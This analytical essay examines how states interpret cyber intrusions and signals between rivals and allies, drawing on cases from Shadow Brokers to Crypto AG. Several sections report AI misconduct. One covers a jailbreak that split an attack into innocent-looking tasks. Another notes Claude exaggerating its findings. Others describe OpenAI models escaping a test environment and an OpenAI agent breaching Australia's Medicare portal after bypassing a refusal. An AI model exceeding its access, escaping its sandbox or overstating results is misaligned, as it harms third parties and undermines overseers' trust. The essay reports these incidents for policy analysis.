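If B finds A's operators inside the port authority's network, it has good evidence that A can get in but much weaker evidence of why A did so. The political scientist Ben Buchanan called this problem the cybersecurity dilemma in his 2017 book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. He adapted the older security dilemma, in which a state arms only to protect itself but frightens its neighbours, who then arm too.

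In Buchanan's account, states have defensive reasons to break into each other's networks. They want to see what attacks a rival is planning, and because access takes a long time to gain, they want it well before any war. If the rival finds the intruder, assumes the worst and breaks into the first state's networks in return, both end up less safe.

An intruder's location can help B judge whether it is spying or preparing an attack. Suppose one in ten of A's intrusions into the ports is preparation for an attack and the rest are spying. B's engineers expect to find an attacker in the crane controls 80% of the time and a spy there 10% of the time, and otherwise to find either in the office network. The chance that an intruder is an attacker then rises from 10% to 47% if they find it in the crane controls, and falls to about 2% if they find it in the office network.

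AI makes this clue less useful. An attacker used to need weeks to get from the email server to the cranes, so it had to be in position near the cranes beforehand. If a model can get there overnight, the attacker can wait in the office network, where it looks like a spy. Suppose B now expects to find attackers in the crane controls only 20% of the time. Then the probability that an intruder is an attacker is 18% if B finds it in the crane controls and 9% if B finds it in the email, so the intruder's location no longer gives B a strong warning or much reassurance.

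B also has to act on these numbers. If an attack on unprepared ports would do ten times as much harm as switching them to manual control, B should switch whenever it thinks an attack is more than 10% likely. Most of the intrusions that lead it to switch will be espionage. A's satellites may then show B preparing for a conflict, and A's analysts will have to judge whether B is defending itself or planning an attack.

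The dilemma is worst where nuclear weapons are involved. Some American early-warning systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a rival fighting a conventional war would want to know what those systems can detect. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) pointed out that the target could mistake spying on such systems for a destructive attack.

### Can a cyber operation carry a message?

Scholars disagree about whether a state can communicate anything by breaking into a rival's network. In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan doubted that it could communicate much, and concluded that, with the capabilities of the time, cyber power had limited effectiveness as an independent tool of coercion. Coercion requires a state to communicate its threat clearly, make compliance preferable to resistance, be believed, and reassure the target that it will stop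 if the target gives way. Cyber operations do badly on several of these requirements. The target may not notice the operation, may blame somebody else, or may mistake it for ordinary spying. It also cannot easily check that the intruder has left.

In *Covert Communication*, a study of covert action in general, Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued that rival governments often understand and believe the signals in each other's covert actions. Many scholars had assumed that secret acts make poor signals because leaders who act in secret do not stake their reputations in public. But a state that secretly arms one side in a foreign war spends money it cannot recover and risks retaliation, and its rival's intelligence service can see this even if newspapers cannot.

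On both views, an operation that the target never notices cannot be a signal. They differ over what happens once the target has noticed. Carson and Yarhi-Milo's argument works best for operations that are expensive and risky. AI will weaken the argument from expense, since a break-in that costs a few hundred dollars in computing is hardly a sacrifice. The risk of retaliation remains, and it is probably the main reason B should take an intrusion by A's government seriously as a sign of resolve.

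### The Shadow Brokers, 2016

On 13 August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted hacking tools online and offered to auction more. It said it had taken them from the Equation Group, the security company Kaspersky's name for a highly skilled group of hackers that most experts believed was the NSA. Cisco soon confirmed that one of the exploits used a previously unknown flaw in its firewalls, so the tools were real.

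The leaked files were excellent evidence of American capability, though out of date, since the newest came from 2013. It was much harder to tell what message the leak was meant to send. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, wrote on Twitter that circumstantial evidence pointed to Russia. He thought the leak was probably a warning that somebody could prove American responsibility for attacks launched from the server that had held the tools. The timing fitted his reading, because Washington was then deciding how to respond to the hacking of the Democratic National Committee.

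If Snowden was right, the Shadow Brokers' warning was meant for a few dozen American officials and was hidden inside a comic sales pitch in broken English. But the group may have wanted money, or an angry insider may have wanted to embarrass the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the files. The case mostly supports Borghard and Lonergan, because years later outsiders still cannot agree that anybody was signalling.

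Whatever message the Shadow Brokers meant to send, their leak harmed other people. In April 2017 the group published exploits for Windows flaws that Microsoft had just patched. Attackers then used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused $10 billion in damage, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*.

In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group had been using versions of Equation Group tools since at least March 2016, months before the first leak, and may have captured them during an American attack. Anyone who found that code in a victim's network in the spring of 2016 and recognised its style would have wrongly blamed the United States.

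### Implants in Russia's power grid, 2019

On 15 June 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States was stepping up its intrusions into Russia's power grid. Current and former officials told the paper that American operators had placed potentially crippling code inside Russian systems, both to warn President Putin and to prepare for a conflict. Officials at the National Security Council declined to comment but said they had no national security concerns about the story's details. The reporters took this as a possible sign that Washington wanted Russia to notice some of the intrusions.

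If so, the newspaper solved one of the problems Borghard and Lonergan identified, since Moscow could hardly miss the message. Then President Trump called the story untrue and accused the paper of "a virtual act of treason". The reporters had also written that two administration officials believed Trump had not been briefed in detail on the implants. A threat is less credible if the person who would have to carry it out denies that it exists.

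The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that cyberwar against Russia was hypothetically possible if the report was true. He added that foreigners attacked important parts of the Russian economy all the time and that Russian agencies dealt with the attacks. Moscow had therefore understood the threat, but its public answer does not show whether it believed the threat.

It is still disputed how far the Americans had got, whether they could have cut the power, and whether the officials who spoke were carrying out a plan or just talking. It is also impossible to tell whether the warning worked, because Russia had not publicly blacked out an American city before June 2019 and has not done so since. To a Russian engineer searching the grid, the implants would have looked the same whether they were meant to deter an attack or to begin one.

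### Volt Typhoon and a meeting in Geneva, 2024

American agencies thought they could solve Buchanan's dilemma in the case of Volt Typhoon, a group they accuse of entering US infrastructure for China. In February 2024 they said that the group's choice of targets and behaviour did not fit traditional espionage, and concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis. Beijing denied involvement and blamed a criminal gang.

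In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had met secretly with the outgoing Biden administration in Geneva the previous December. After the Americans raised the intrusions, Wang Lei, a senior cyber official from China's foreign ministry, linked them to American support for Taiwan. His words were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but most of the Americans in the room heard a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan.

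Carson and Yarhi-Milo's argument fits this case well. The intrusions were secret, the conversation was private, and the receivers thought they had understood both. The American agencies had already found the intruders, so the remark did not have to prove any capability, only convey its purpose. A China specialist at a security company told the Journal that an official would probably admit such a thing, even in private, only on instructions from the top of the government.

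The public has only the Americans' account of Wang's remark, which weakens it as evidence. China's embassy responded by accusing the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China. Wang may have been complaining about Taiwan without meaning to confess, and officials who already believed that Volt Typhoon was Chinese would readily have taken his remark as a confession. Still, if an analyst thought beforehand that the link to Taiwan was 60% likely, and that Wang was three times as likely to speak this way if the link was real than if it was not, the remark should have raised the estimate to about 82%.

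### A Chinese campaign on an American model

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's model, Claude, against about 30 organisations, which Krishnan says included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security firm. They broke into a few of the targets.

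Nobody in this case was trying to send a signal, so an American analyst has to infer what the campaign reveals unintentionally. It is good evidence that the group was willing to let AI do most of an operation, but weak evidence about China's own models. The group chose a service whose provider could read every request, which may mean that it had nothing as good at home. It may equally mean that the group was saving its better tools for more valuable targets, or did not expect anyone to look.

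Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for others to check its account. The company has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it watches them closely. But Anthropic also reported that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. A company that only wanted to impress would have had little reason to mention this.

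Analysts can easily read too much into which model an attacker uses. Here a Chinese group seems to have used an American model. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by two OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. It turned to the open-weight GLM 5.2 because the leading commercial models it tried first had safeguards that blocked the attack code it needed to submit (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). If B finds an American model inside its ports, the model's origin is only weak evidence of who was using it.

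### The agent in the Medicare portal

Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI said it was responsible several days later. NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* uses the episode to imagine a worse case in which criminals use an AI agent to take down part of the American power grid, politicians blame China, and a rash president retaliates. Shashank Joshi of The Economist replied that the United States was unlikely to blame China wrongly, and that retaliation for cyberattacks has generally stayed limited. NonZero responded that Joshi's argument assumes a careful president who listens to competent advisers.

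History supports Joshi's point about limited retaliation, and the NonZero article itself calls the scenario unlikely within a year or two. But an Australian case shows how long a government can go without knowing what happened.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into Medicare's statistics portal and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said this happened in June 2026 during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that it had no evidence of access to patients' records. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, citing Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, although other reports of his remarks say June.

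Australia's security agencies did not notice the OpenAI agent's breach of Medicare. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a department's generic address. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing with the company twelve days later. Prime Minister Albanese then made the breach public, still assuming there was a commercial reason for the agent's interest in spending on medicines. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent had got round a refusal on its own initiative, adding, "It wasn't asked to." The country's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, was still investigating, and three other government systems may have been affected, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*.

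Australia is an American ally, and it learned of the breach from the company responsible. If B's engineers had instead found the agent themselves, during the week B was preparing its blockade, they would have seen an intruder working from servers in A, using a previously unknown flaw, and copying unpublished government data. A human spy would have done the same. No rule for interpreting the evidence would have led them to guess that the agent was trying to complete an exercise.

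There have been other such accidents. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, notes that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its model had compromised outside organisations from a partner's test environment. The more such accidents there are, the less B should assume that an AI agent in its network is there on A's orders.

A could also use an accident as an excuse, so B has to decide when to believe it. Suppose B has found an agent and thinks an accident and a deliberate operation equally likely. If A calls it an accident only after B complains, B learns almost nothing. A government caught spying might make that claim 80% of the time and an innocent one 95% of the time, which moves B's estimate that it was an accident to 54%. The claim is far more convincing if A reports the agent before B finds it. An innocent government might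 do that 60% of the time, but one with a working operation perhaps only 5% of the time, since it would be exposing the operation. B's estimate then rises to 92%. OpenAI's email to Australia was late and badly addressed, but it arrived before anyone had caught the agent, and it was more believable because the company also disclosed the flaw.

### What the US–China dialogue offers

The United States and China now have a channel for such reports, at least on paper. They held one round of talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume talks. The first of the new sessions took place in September as part of their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

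Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. At earlier talks, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that China's foreign ministry also promised a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces.

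The governments described the agreement in different words. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence". The difference is probably harmless, but it is an odd way to start a project meant to prevent misunderstandings.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the U.S.-China channel, what the two sides would have to report, or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who compared the channel with Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow and warned that, without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

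An alert channel meant to prevent misreading should cover any case in which an AI system enters the other country's government or infrastructure networks without permission, however little data it takes. The owner of a network cannot know that an intrusion is harmless when it first finds one. A channel limited to national security threats would probably have left out the Medicare breach, since Marles described the data as "not particularly sensitive".

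How quickly a state can warn a rival depends on how soon companies report incidents. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an American agent until it knows of the incident itself, and Australia waited at least weeks to learn of one. If a Chinese ministry found the agent first, Beijing would read the warning as an excuse.

Telling China that a model has broken into one of its ministries would also reveal that the model can do so and where the ministry is weak. Chow reported that some former American officials favour the talks because they offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials presumably hope for similar insight into the United States. A government could also stage an "accident" to display a capability. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

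In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help each side interpret the other's published results, because a score means little unless the reader knows how hard the test was. China's public summary did not mention testing.

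After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent announced an agreement that a human should always be involved in major military actions that use AI. His remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention the incident channel. If each side trusted the other to keep this promise, an agent acting on its own would look more like an accident than an attack. But neither side can check whether the other is keeping it, and a single break-in may not count as a major military action. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least agree on what counts as an incident and whom to call.

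## How allies should read each other: sharing, access and spying

Allies expect help from each other and often get it, but they also break into each other's networks. In the port case, suppose B might blockade A's ally, C. Before C decides to hold out, it needs to know whether A can really shut B's ports. It also has to remember that an intelligence service able to get into B's port networks can probably get into C's.

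### What allies have done to each other

For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned it. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF exposed the arrangement in February 2020, after obtaining both agencies' internal histories. The Daily Herald also ran the Post's account, under the headline *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

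The NSA designed the weakness. The machines' output looked random but repeated itself often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern, which could cut months of work to seconds. Crypto sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest. The partners argued about who counted as friendly, and one BND official complained that for the Americans "in the world of intelligence there were no friends." The Americans' targets included Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, all members of NATO.

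The scheme nearly came out in 1992, when Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who didn't know that his machines were rigged. At least six countries, including Italy, cancelled or suspended their contracts, though Iran began buying again almost immediately. Fearing European outrage, the Germans sold their half to the CIA for $17 million in 1993, but the CIA continued the operation until 2018. After the scheme was exposed in 2020, the Swiss government opened an investigation. According to Wikipedia's *Crypto AG*, a parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known about the operation and benefited from it.

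After the Germans left, one of their officers wondered whether Germany was still among the few countries whose messages the Americans did not read. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. A German federal prosecutor opened an investigation the next year and dropped it in 2015 for lack of evidence.

In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR, citing nine unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had used Danish cables and a partnership with Denmark's intelligence service to spy on senior officials in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway between 2012 and 2014. Cyprus Mail's *US spied on Merkel and other Europeans through Danish cables* (2021) traces DR's findings to an internal Danish investigation of 2015. The Danish government had therefore known about the spying for about six years, but Merkel had not, according to DW's *Danish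 secret service helped US spy on Merkel*. DW's *Germany, France demand answers on US-Danish spying scandal* (2021) reported that she and President Emmanuel Macron demanded answers from Washington and Copenhagen.

In 2011 GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, hacked Belgacom, the largest telecoms company in Belgium, a British ally. The Belgian state owned most of Belgacom, whose customers included NATO and the main EU institutions. The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018) describes how GCHQ lured three engineers to a fake LinkedIn page and used their access to reach the most sensitive parts of the network. An email server began to malfunction in 2012, but the company took a year to realise why. The spyware started deleting itself in August 2013, after investigators had made copies, and in September documents from Snowden's archive identified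 GCHQ as the attacker.

The Belgians looked for their own evidence and traced the intruders' rented servers to false identities, one of which used the address of a German theatre. Europol, the EU's police agency, declined to help. Britain also refused, saying that cooperation could endanger its "sovereignty, security and public order", according to the South China Morning Post. The prosecutors' report accused GCHQ of trying to sabotage the investigation (The Brussels Times, *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation*). Prosecutors thought the operation must have had approval at the highest levels in London, but believed they had too little evidence to charge anyone (South China Morning Post, *British spies ‘hacked Belgian telecoms firm for minister’*).

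A lack of evidence was only part of the problem. Investigators discussed asking Snowden to testify, but the senior prosecutor thought this would do too much diplomatic damage. Belgium needed American help to track terrorists, and interviewing Snowden might have put that help at risk. A small state that depends on an ally for protection is badly placed to punish it, or its partners, for spying.

In slides that Le Monde published in 2014, the Canadian signals intelligence agency, CSEC, attributed spyware it called Snowglobe to a French intelligence agency "with moderate certainty" (Marschalek 2015). The targets included Iran's atomic energy organisation, former French colonies and a French-language media organisation, which suggested French interests rather than cybercrime (Le Monde's *La traque de Babar* (2014)). They also included computers in Canada and Norway (Marschalek 2015). The spyware's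 author had used the name Babar, after the elephant in the French children's books.

Bernard Barbier, who had run signals intelligence at France's foreign intelligence service, later settled the matter in a talk to engineering students. "And yes, it was a Frenchman," he said. *Shouting at Americans* recounts that, in the same talk, Barbier said his staff had examined spyware from the French president's office in 2012 and concluded that the Americans had put it there. The president sent him to Washington to shout at them. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, admitted he had never expected to be caught and told Barbier, "You are pretty good." Barbier said that France, as an ally, did not spy on the Americans, but it had spied on Canada, which was also an ally.

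The most recent case has the weakest evidence. In June 2026 American officials told NBC that the Pentagon had classed Israel as a "critical" counterintelligence threat, and the Israeli embassy called the claims baseless and false (The News International's *US identifies Israel as ‘critical’ counterintelligence threat amid rising espionage fears* (2026)). The New York Times named the presidential envoy Steve Witkoff and two senior Pentagon officials as targets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US raises threat level for Israeli espionage to highest ever*. But Barda (2026) objects in *The espionage affair* that the leaked American document reportedly cites concerns and no forensic evidence. A threat rating is an official's judgement about what Israel might do and does not prove that Israel did it.

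### The same countries help each other

Israel had earlier given Washington a valuable warning, the New York Times reported in October 2017. Israeli hackers had broken into the network of Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, and watched Russian government hackers use Kaspersky's software to search customers' computers for American secrets. Israel told the US government, which ordered its agencies to remove the software. Kaspersky denied helping the Russian government.

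In January 2018 the newspaper de Volkskrant and the television programme Nieuwsuur reported that Dutch intelligence had broken into the computers of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, in 2014. The Dutch had also taken over a security camera in the group's building, so they could see who came to work. When the group attacked the US State Department's network, the Dutch warned the Americans.

The rigged cipher machines also helped an ally. During the Falklands War in 1982, the Reagan administration gave Britain intelligence drawn from Argentina's use of Crypto machines.

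### What a warning reveals about the person giving it

A useful warning usually has to include enough detail for the recipient to guess its source. Israel could hardly tell the Americans what the Russians were doing inside Kaspersky without revealing that it was in there too, so the Americans also learned that Israeli operators could hide inside a security company. Sharing like this demonstrates capability to a very small audience, and it is more convincing than a boast because the recipient can often check the result.

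The recipient can then give the source away. In 2017 American officials told reporters about a Western ally's access to the Russians' security camera. The ally was the Netherlands, and the Dutch were furious. Argentina came to suspect its cipher machines after the Falklands War, but it kept buying them after Crypto's scientific adviser went to Buenos Aires, blamed an old speech scrambler and called the main product "unbreakable". In 1986 President Reagan described on television the messages that Libya's embassy in East Berlin had sent home about the bombing of a nightclub. Iran knew that Libya used the same machines as it did, and its suspicions led to the salesman's arrest six years later.

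The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each ally has a 5% chance of leaking a secret, telling all 31 of a NATO member's allies creates about an 80% chance that at least one will. A can reduce the risk by removing details that point to the source, but those are often the details that would let C check the warning.

AI makes this choice harder for A. Suppose C's ports use the same crane software as B's, and A's model has found a serious flaw in it. If A tells C, C will want the maker to fix it, and B will get the patch too. If A keeps quiet, C's cranes stay open to anyone else whose model finds the flaw. A could ask C to disconnect its cranes from the internet without explaining why, which would protect C and leave A able to use the exploit against B. But C would then be acting on an unexplained request about its ports from the ally best able to break into them.

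### What the cases can prove

States can reasonably expect an ally's help against a common enemy, but they should not assume that the ally won't spy on them, since allies often do both. Germany shared the profits of Crypto with the United States, which later eavesdropped on the German chancellor. Barbier praised the Germans as solid partners although, as Grigsby points out, news reports had revealed that the BND spied on France.

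Outsiders know only the cases that somebody exposed. These are enough to show that alliances do not rule out spying, but not how common it is. The evidence on Merkel's phone, Belgacom and Snowglobe all came from Snowden's archive, and Denmark began its internal investigation after his leaks. Because Snowden was an NSA contractor, his files contain a lot about the agency and its closest partners and little about, say, whether Italy spies on Greece.

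Unlike the cases that victims discovered, the archive also covers operations nobody had noticed, so it isn't skewed toward careless spying. The Intercept found GCHQ target lists in the archive that included the governments or companies of Ireland and Turkey. Helpful sharing is also secret, and much of it is probably routine, so outsiders can't tell whether allies help each other ten times or a thousand times for each time they spy on each other.

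Known cases may understate the penalties for spying on allies. Britain faced no sanctions and paid no compensation over Belgacom, and Germany's prosecutor charged nobody. But governments probably avoid the operations that would harm them most if exposed, so the known cases may be those in which the spies had good reason to expect forgiveness. The Americans did limit their spying. According to the Crypto histories, they were willing to spy on "all but" their closest allies.

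Other penalties are slow or private. Belgacom committed more than $55 million to better security, which makes the next intrusion harder for everyone, including Britain. An ally that trusts a partner less can send it fewer reports. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told de Volkskrant that they no longer shared everything with the Americans, though they were more worried about politics in Washington than about spying.

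Finding nothing should not reassure C much. If C thinks there is a 50% chance that A is in its networks, and it would detect A there in only one year out of ten, a year without a detection lowers its estimate only to 47%.

### Sharing weapons that don't last

Smeets argued in his article on transitoriness that the short life of cyber weapons also changes allies' incentives to cooperate on offence. For example, suppose an exploit is worth 1 for each year it works. If A shares it, C gets the same use of it, but the chance that it survives each year falls by ten percentage points, because C might use it carelessly or leak it.

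| Chance of surviving a year if A keeps it secret | Value to A if secret | Value to A, and to C, if shared | A's loss | C's gain for each 1 that A loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 5 |

A state that shares a long-lived exploit gives up as much as its ally gains, so it would want a lot in return. It gives up little by sharing an exploit that will probably stop working within two years, which makes an exchange easier to arrange. If AI speeds up the rediscovery of exploits, allies should become more willing to share them.

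AI also makes shared exploits less useful. If A and C each hold 100 exploits and have five in common, swapping gives each of them 95 new ones. If similar models lead them to 33 of the same flaws, each gains only 67. And if C can make an exploit in an afternoon, it would much rather have A's model than A's exploits.

Similar stocks give allies a self-interested reason to coordinate. If C uses one of the 33 shared flaws and the victim reports it, A loses an exploit that it never gave to anyone. Services already run into each other. In another part of the Snowglobe presentation, CSEC noted that "foreign and friendly actors" often turned up during its hacking, and listed "de-confliction" as a topic. To avoid spoiling each other's work, A and C would have to compare lists, which neither wants to hand over. A cryptographic method called private set intersection could let them find the flaws they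 share without revealing the rest. Both would first have to describe the same flaw in exactly the same way, which is hard. A dishonest partner could also pad its list with guesses to find out what the other holds.

### Who was allowed to use Mythos

Allies can now give each other access to restricted AI models, or take it away. Most of the organisations with access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 were American, though the UK AI Security Institute also had it. Other allies had to wait. By early June Anthropic had offered the EU access after talks, and had reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks. OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to its own cyber model. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) observed that most of the rest of the world had no access. According to Just Security,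 Europeans were asking why a private American company was making decisions that mattered so much to their security.

The American government's export order of 12 June shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and treated Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan the same as other foreign countries. According to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026), 200 institutions in 15 countries lost a tool they had been using to look for vulnerabilities. Macron called it a "wake-up call". Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country relying on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight".

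About two weeks later, Washington restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). News that it would lift the controls did not come until 1 July (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). In the 19 days between the order and that news, an attacker working at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace on the hardest British range could have made about thirty attempts, one after another.

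An ally could easily read too much hostility into this. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*), and officials were worried about Chinese and Russian military users. The episode suggests that Washington will accept harm to allies as a side effect and that American users will get their access back first. It is poor evidence that Washington distrusts London or Paris. The G7 governments discussed a "trusted partner" scheme that week, which would at least put the order of access in writing.

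Even reliable access to A's model carries risks for C. If C uses it to scan its port software, the company that runs the model receives a list of C's weaknesses, and A's government may be able to get that list. C also has to trust that it received the same model as everybody else, as buyers of Crypto AG cipher machines once did. It can test this by planting a few serious flaws in the code and checking whether the model reports them. That would reveal a generally weakened model, but not one that overlooked only a particular flaw A was using.

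### What middle powers can do without it

Just Security says governments without their own frontier models can try to catch up, hedge between American and Chinese models, or make deals with the United States. Chatham House sees a choice between aligning with a superpower and coordinating with other middle powers, and prefers coordination. A country can offer data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access, but no such deal guarantees it the best model in a crisis. Chatham House would instead strengthen the existing network through which the EU, Britain, Japan, Kenya and others share information about AI risks, so that it can support joint response teams. Members could also bargain with AI companies as a bloc, and countries such as Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels for emergencies.

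Coordination would help these countries respond to attacks, but pooling information would not give them a model that none of them has. Chatham House itself expects the next advance of this kind to come from the United States or China. The best model most middle powers can get without anyone's permission is an open-weight one, several months behind the best closed models. But most criminals will be using the same open-weight models, so defenders who scan their own systems promptly start on equal terms with them. The lag leaves C exposed mainly to states and companies with better models, including A.

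### Weighing a warning that C cannot check

On 23 February 2022 Bruno Kahl, the head of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, arrived in Kyiv confident that Russia would not invade. Russia attacked at about 4 a.m. the next day, and he had to leave the city among the refugees. American and British officials had warned of an attack, but the Germans and the French doubted the warnings and could not check them independently, according to *Cómo las potencias medianas están replanteándose el espionaje* (2026), an Economist article published in Spanish by Infobae.

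Doubt was reasonable, but it did not justify doing little. A sceptical government might have thought an invasion 20% likely, and expected Washington to give a warning 90% of the time if an attack was coming and half the time if none was. The warning should then have raised its estimate to 31%. If the losses from being caught unprepared would be five times the expense of preparing, it should have prepared at any estimate above 20%, even though it could still have said truthfully that it did not believe the Americans.

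C should also ask which part of a warning it can test. Berlin could not check Washington's 2022 warning, because it was about Vladimir Putin's intentions, but the Americans could check the Dutch warning by inspecting the State Department's own network. If A tells C that B is preparing to attack C's ports, C should ask for something it can look for in its own systems, such as a file name or the address that an intruder's program contacts. A can often provide this without revealing how it knows.

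Some warnings come with advice that benefits the sender. Crypto's American owners worked to get governments to buy its machines instead of a competitor's. If A warns that C's encryption is unsafe and recommends a particular replacement, C should ask experts outside A whether the replacement is sound. Advice that would make the sender's spying harder, such as the encryption upgrade that Britain endorsed in December 2026, deserves more trust.

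### Testing together or building your own

A joint test would remove some of the need for trust. C could build a copy of its port network in a closed range, and A could bring its model. Both governments would agree on the rules beforehand, including whether defenders were present, and watch the test. This would give C better evidence of what A's model could do than a press release would, without revealing anything about B's ports. C would also get a list of flaws to repair in its own network.

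A would still decide which model to bring, so a weak performance might mean only that A had held back its best one. The result would also go out of date. A test from a year ago understates the length of task that models can complete about sixfold, at the doubling rate that the British institute estimated in February. C would have to keep asking for tests, and A could refuse when C most wanted one.

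This is why many governments are also spending on their own intelligence gathering. Japan is building a foreign spy service almost from scratch, Sweden is creating a new civilian one, and Germany hopes to give its spies wider powers, according to Infobae. The Economist attributes much of this to President Trump's treatment of allies, including a brief halt in 2025 to American intelligence sharing with Ukraine. A former American intelligence official told its reporters that at least one ally is planning for the United States to stop sharing intelligence.

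Independent means of checking an ally's claims are expensive, and countries that each build their own services will duplicate a lot of work. But C can check A's claims without a model as good as A's, because confirming a flaw from a good description is much easier than finding it. C needs engineers who can reproduce a finding, detailed logs of its own networks, and an open-weight model to help search them. Barbier got a hearing in Washington because France could trace the spyware in its president's office. Belgium did not get one in London.

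A also gains if C can check its warnings, because C will act on the true ones sooner and will have something to trade. But the logs that would let C confirm a warning about B would also help C find A's operators. So if A has operators in C's networks, it has a reason to prefer that C be unable to check its warnings.
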